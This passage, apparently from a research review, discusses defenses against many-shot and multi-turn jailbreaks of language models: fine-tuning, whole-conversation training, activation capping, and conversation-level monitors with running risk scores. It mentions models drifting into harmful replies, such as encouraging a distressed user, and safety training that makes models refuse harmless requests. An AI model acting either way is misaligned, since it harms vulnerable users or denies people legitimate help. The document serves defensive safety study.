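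Fine-tuning did change the slope. The line became practically flat for insults but still sloped downward for the first set of harmful questions. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that harmful replies to those questions would begin to appear at around 256 examples, far more than the model's context window could hold in their setup.

They attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the made-up labels in the training data. The length of the training attacks may also matter. They tested at 48 examples after training on attacks at least that long, while Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30. A model may learn to resist attacks of familiar lengths but still be vulnerable to longer ones. The second set of harmful questions never appeared in training, so at least some of what the model learned carried over to new questions.

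The side effects were mostly mild. The tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than before and learned a new number pattern from examples just as well. This is evidence that removing the attack does not also remove useful in-context learning, although the training data had included number puzzles. In long ordinary chats, however, judges preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the tuned model's 18 to 22%. All the replies were appropriate when judged separately, and the preference seemed to reflect style, since the tuned model used fewer lists and explained less.

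### Training for conversations

No single message in a multi-turn jailbreak has to look like an attack, so training on many-shot examples may not help. Circuit breakers gave much less protection against automated Crescendo attacks than against single-turn attacks. Training on whole conversations seems like a natural alternative, but whether it is necessary depends on why multi-turn attacks succeed.

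*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) applies the whole-conversation approach to models that process images as well as text. It uses reinforcement learning designed for multi-turn dialogue and reports significant gains on a multi-turn safety test. Reinforcement learning alone wasn't enough, so the researchers first had to teach the models standard forms of refusal, after which helpfulness improved too. The older LLaVA-NeXT gained much more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which the researchers attribute to LLaVA-NeXT's weaker initial safety. Gains on small or old models may therefore overstate what the same training would do for a frontier model.

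*TRACE* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies to single requests, then tests it on multi-turn attacks. In support, it cites earlier work in which varying a single-turn attack recovered much of the advantage of a multi-turn one. Training on single requests should also help in conversations if attackers succeed over many turns mainly because they get more attempts, but it should help less if the history itself lowers the threshold.

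Researchers could compare single-message training with conversation training by training one copy of a model on each, using equal amounts of data. They would then give both copies the same fixed conversation histories, followed by the same final messages. An adaptive attacker would not suit this test because it would send the two copies different messages.

*TRACE* also notes that safety training often reduces a model's other abilities and makes it refuse harmless requests, and that the protection often doesn't last once a company has released the model's weights, since other people can continue the training.

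Training a model to reason before it answers is a different kind of defense, and it removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that, besides the training itself, another possible reason is that the software deleted the written reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led the models to work on each turn more independently.

Instructing a model to recheck its work helped much less. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checking filled their context windows and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

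### Capping activations

Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, a defense against drift away from the assistant persona. It intervenes only when the model's position on the Assistant Axis falls below a chosen minimum, whereas ordinary steering adds the same push to every token, whether or not the model has drifted.

Let h be the activation vector, v the axis scaled to a length of one, and τ the minimum position. The current position is the dot product h · v. If it is below τ, the software has to add some multiple c of v that brings it up to τ:

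(h + c v) · v = τ

Because v · v = 1, this gives c = τ − h · v. If the position is already at or above τ, c should be zero. One formula covers both cases:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose h = (1, 2), v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3. The position of h along the axis is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, which is 0.8 too low, so the formula adds 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (1.48, 2.64), whose position is 3. If h is (3, 2) instead, its position is 3.4 and the formula leaves h unchanged. In both cases, the part of h at right angles to the axis stays the same, so the method can in principle keep most of what the model represents about the subject of the conversation.

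Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions in a large sample of replies, some from the default assistant and some from other characters. They say this is close to the assistant's average position. If so, capping also changes many ordinary replies and could do harm even when the model hasn't drifted.

Capping a single layer had little effect, so the researchers capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. This cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks that assigned the model a character. Performance didn't drop on four tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

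Most of these jailbreaks had succeeded without capping, so a 60% reduction would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working. The researchers also picked the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on the same kinds of test, which usually makes the best setting look somewhat better than it would on new data.

They then replayed the user's messages from four conversations that had gone wrong, this time with capping. In one, Llama had originally encouraged a user who spoke of leaving the world behind. Now its replies treated the messages as signs of serious distress. In another, Qwen still played the information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

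The capability tests leave out creative writing, which capping is most likely to damage. A novelist who asks for a bitter narrator wants the model to move away from its usual voice, and the minimum position that capping enforces might make every character sound measured and professional. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, so users of a closed model can't apply it themselves.

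A more basic objection is that the axis may change meaning during a conversation. If it reversed, as Gemma's direction for factuality did, capping would push the model further from its normal behavior. Lu and colleagues concede that a single straight direction probably can't capture the whole persona.

Four replayed conversations are too few to be conclusive. Researchers could recompute the axis separately from replies at turn 1 and turn 50 and measure the angle between the two axes. They could also cap unrelated directions as a control, since steering gpt-oss-20B failed a similar test. Ackerman and Panickssery also tried steering as a defense against many-shot attacks, but every version either was too weak to help or disrupted normal processing.

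### Watching the whole conversation

A company can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate system read the conversation. In the long adversarial conversations that Salmani and Lewis studied, the user's messages became milder while the replies got worse, so a filter that checked each user message alone would have missed much of the danger. Salmani and Lewis call for safeguards that track risk as it builds over the conversation.

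A simple version keeps a running score. Suppose a classifier gives each message a risk between 0 and 1, and the software computes

new score = 0.8 × old score + risk of the new message

If every message has a risk of 0.3, a filter that blocks single messages above 0.5 blocks none of them. The running score goes from 0.3 to 0.54, 0.73, 0.89 and 1.01, so an alarm set at 1 goes off at the fifth message. In a conversation where every message has a risk of 0.1, the score levels off at 0.5 and the alarm never goes off.

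A score like this can't detect that a question is dangerous only because of something the user said an hour earlier. The classifier has to read the earlier text too. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, a 2026 paper, proposes a detector for this purpose. If the detector reread the whole conversation at each turn, it would process 5,050 turns of text over 100 turns instead of 100, unless it reused stored results. *Defensive M2S* (2026) trains such classifiers on compressed conversations, which shortens the input, but the compression may drop the sentence that made the question dangerous.

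False alarms limit how a company can use a detector's results. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 dangerous ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Actual error rates can be much higher, as they were for the judges in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, although that benchmark wasn't designed to represent ordinary traffic.

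The response to an alarm should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Switching to a more cautious model by mistake does the user little harm. Ending the chat, as OpenAI plans to do when a user appears to be fixating on violence, immediately stops any feedback between user and model, but it could also cut off a crime novelist or someone in distress who has no one else to talk to. If the danger is real, the system also needs some record of the old chat, because the user can open a new one.

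Lu and colleagues suggest using a model's position on the Assistant Axis as a live measure of drift. This would take little extra compute because the model already computes the activations. Used alone, the measure would raise false alarms, because a model can move far along the axis without doing anything harmful. It might work better as a trigger for running a slower classifier on the text.

### Which results would decide between the explanations

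Deleting the history and ending the chat should work under any explanation, so their success doesn't help identify the right one. The other defenses are more informative. For each explanation, the table lists a defense it favors and a result that would count against that explanation.

| Explanation | Defense it favors | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The history is evidence about what kind of assistant is replying | Strong evidence of a different assistant | The same refusal works far better after the examples than before them |
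| Recent text outweighs older instructions | Repeating the instructions near the end | A reminder works equally well wherever it appears |
| Examples act like temporary training | Adding an example of the right behavior | Real training on the same examples moves the activations in a different direction |
| Earlier mistakes lead to new ones | Correcting or removing mistakes, or reasoning afresh | Correcting the mistakes doesn't help when the length stays the same |
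| The model leaves its assistant persona | Activation capping | Capping unrelated directions works equally well |
| Gradual escalation hides the harm | Training on whole conversations | The last message succeeds just as often in a fresh chat |
| Attackers succeed through repeated attempts | Training on single messages and limiting attempts | The same message succeeds more often later in a conversation |
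| The user and the model reinforce each other | Interrupting the exchange | Drift is just as large when the user's messages don't respond to the model |
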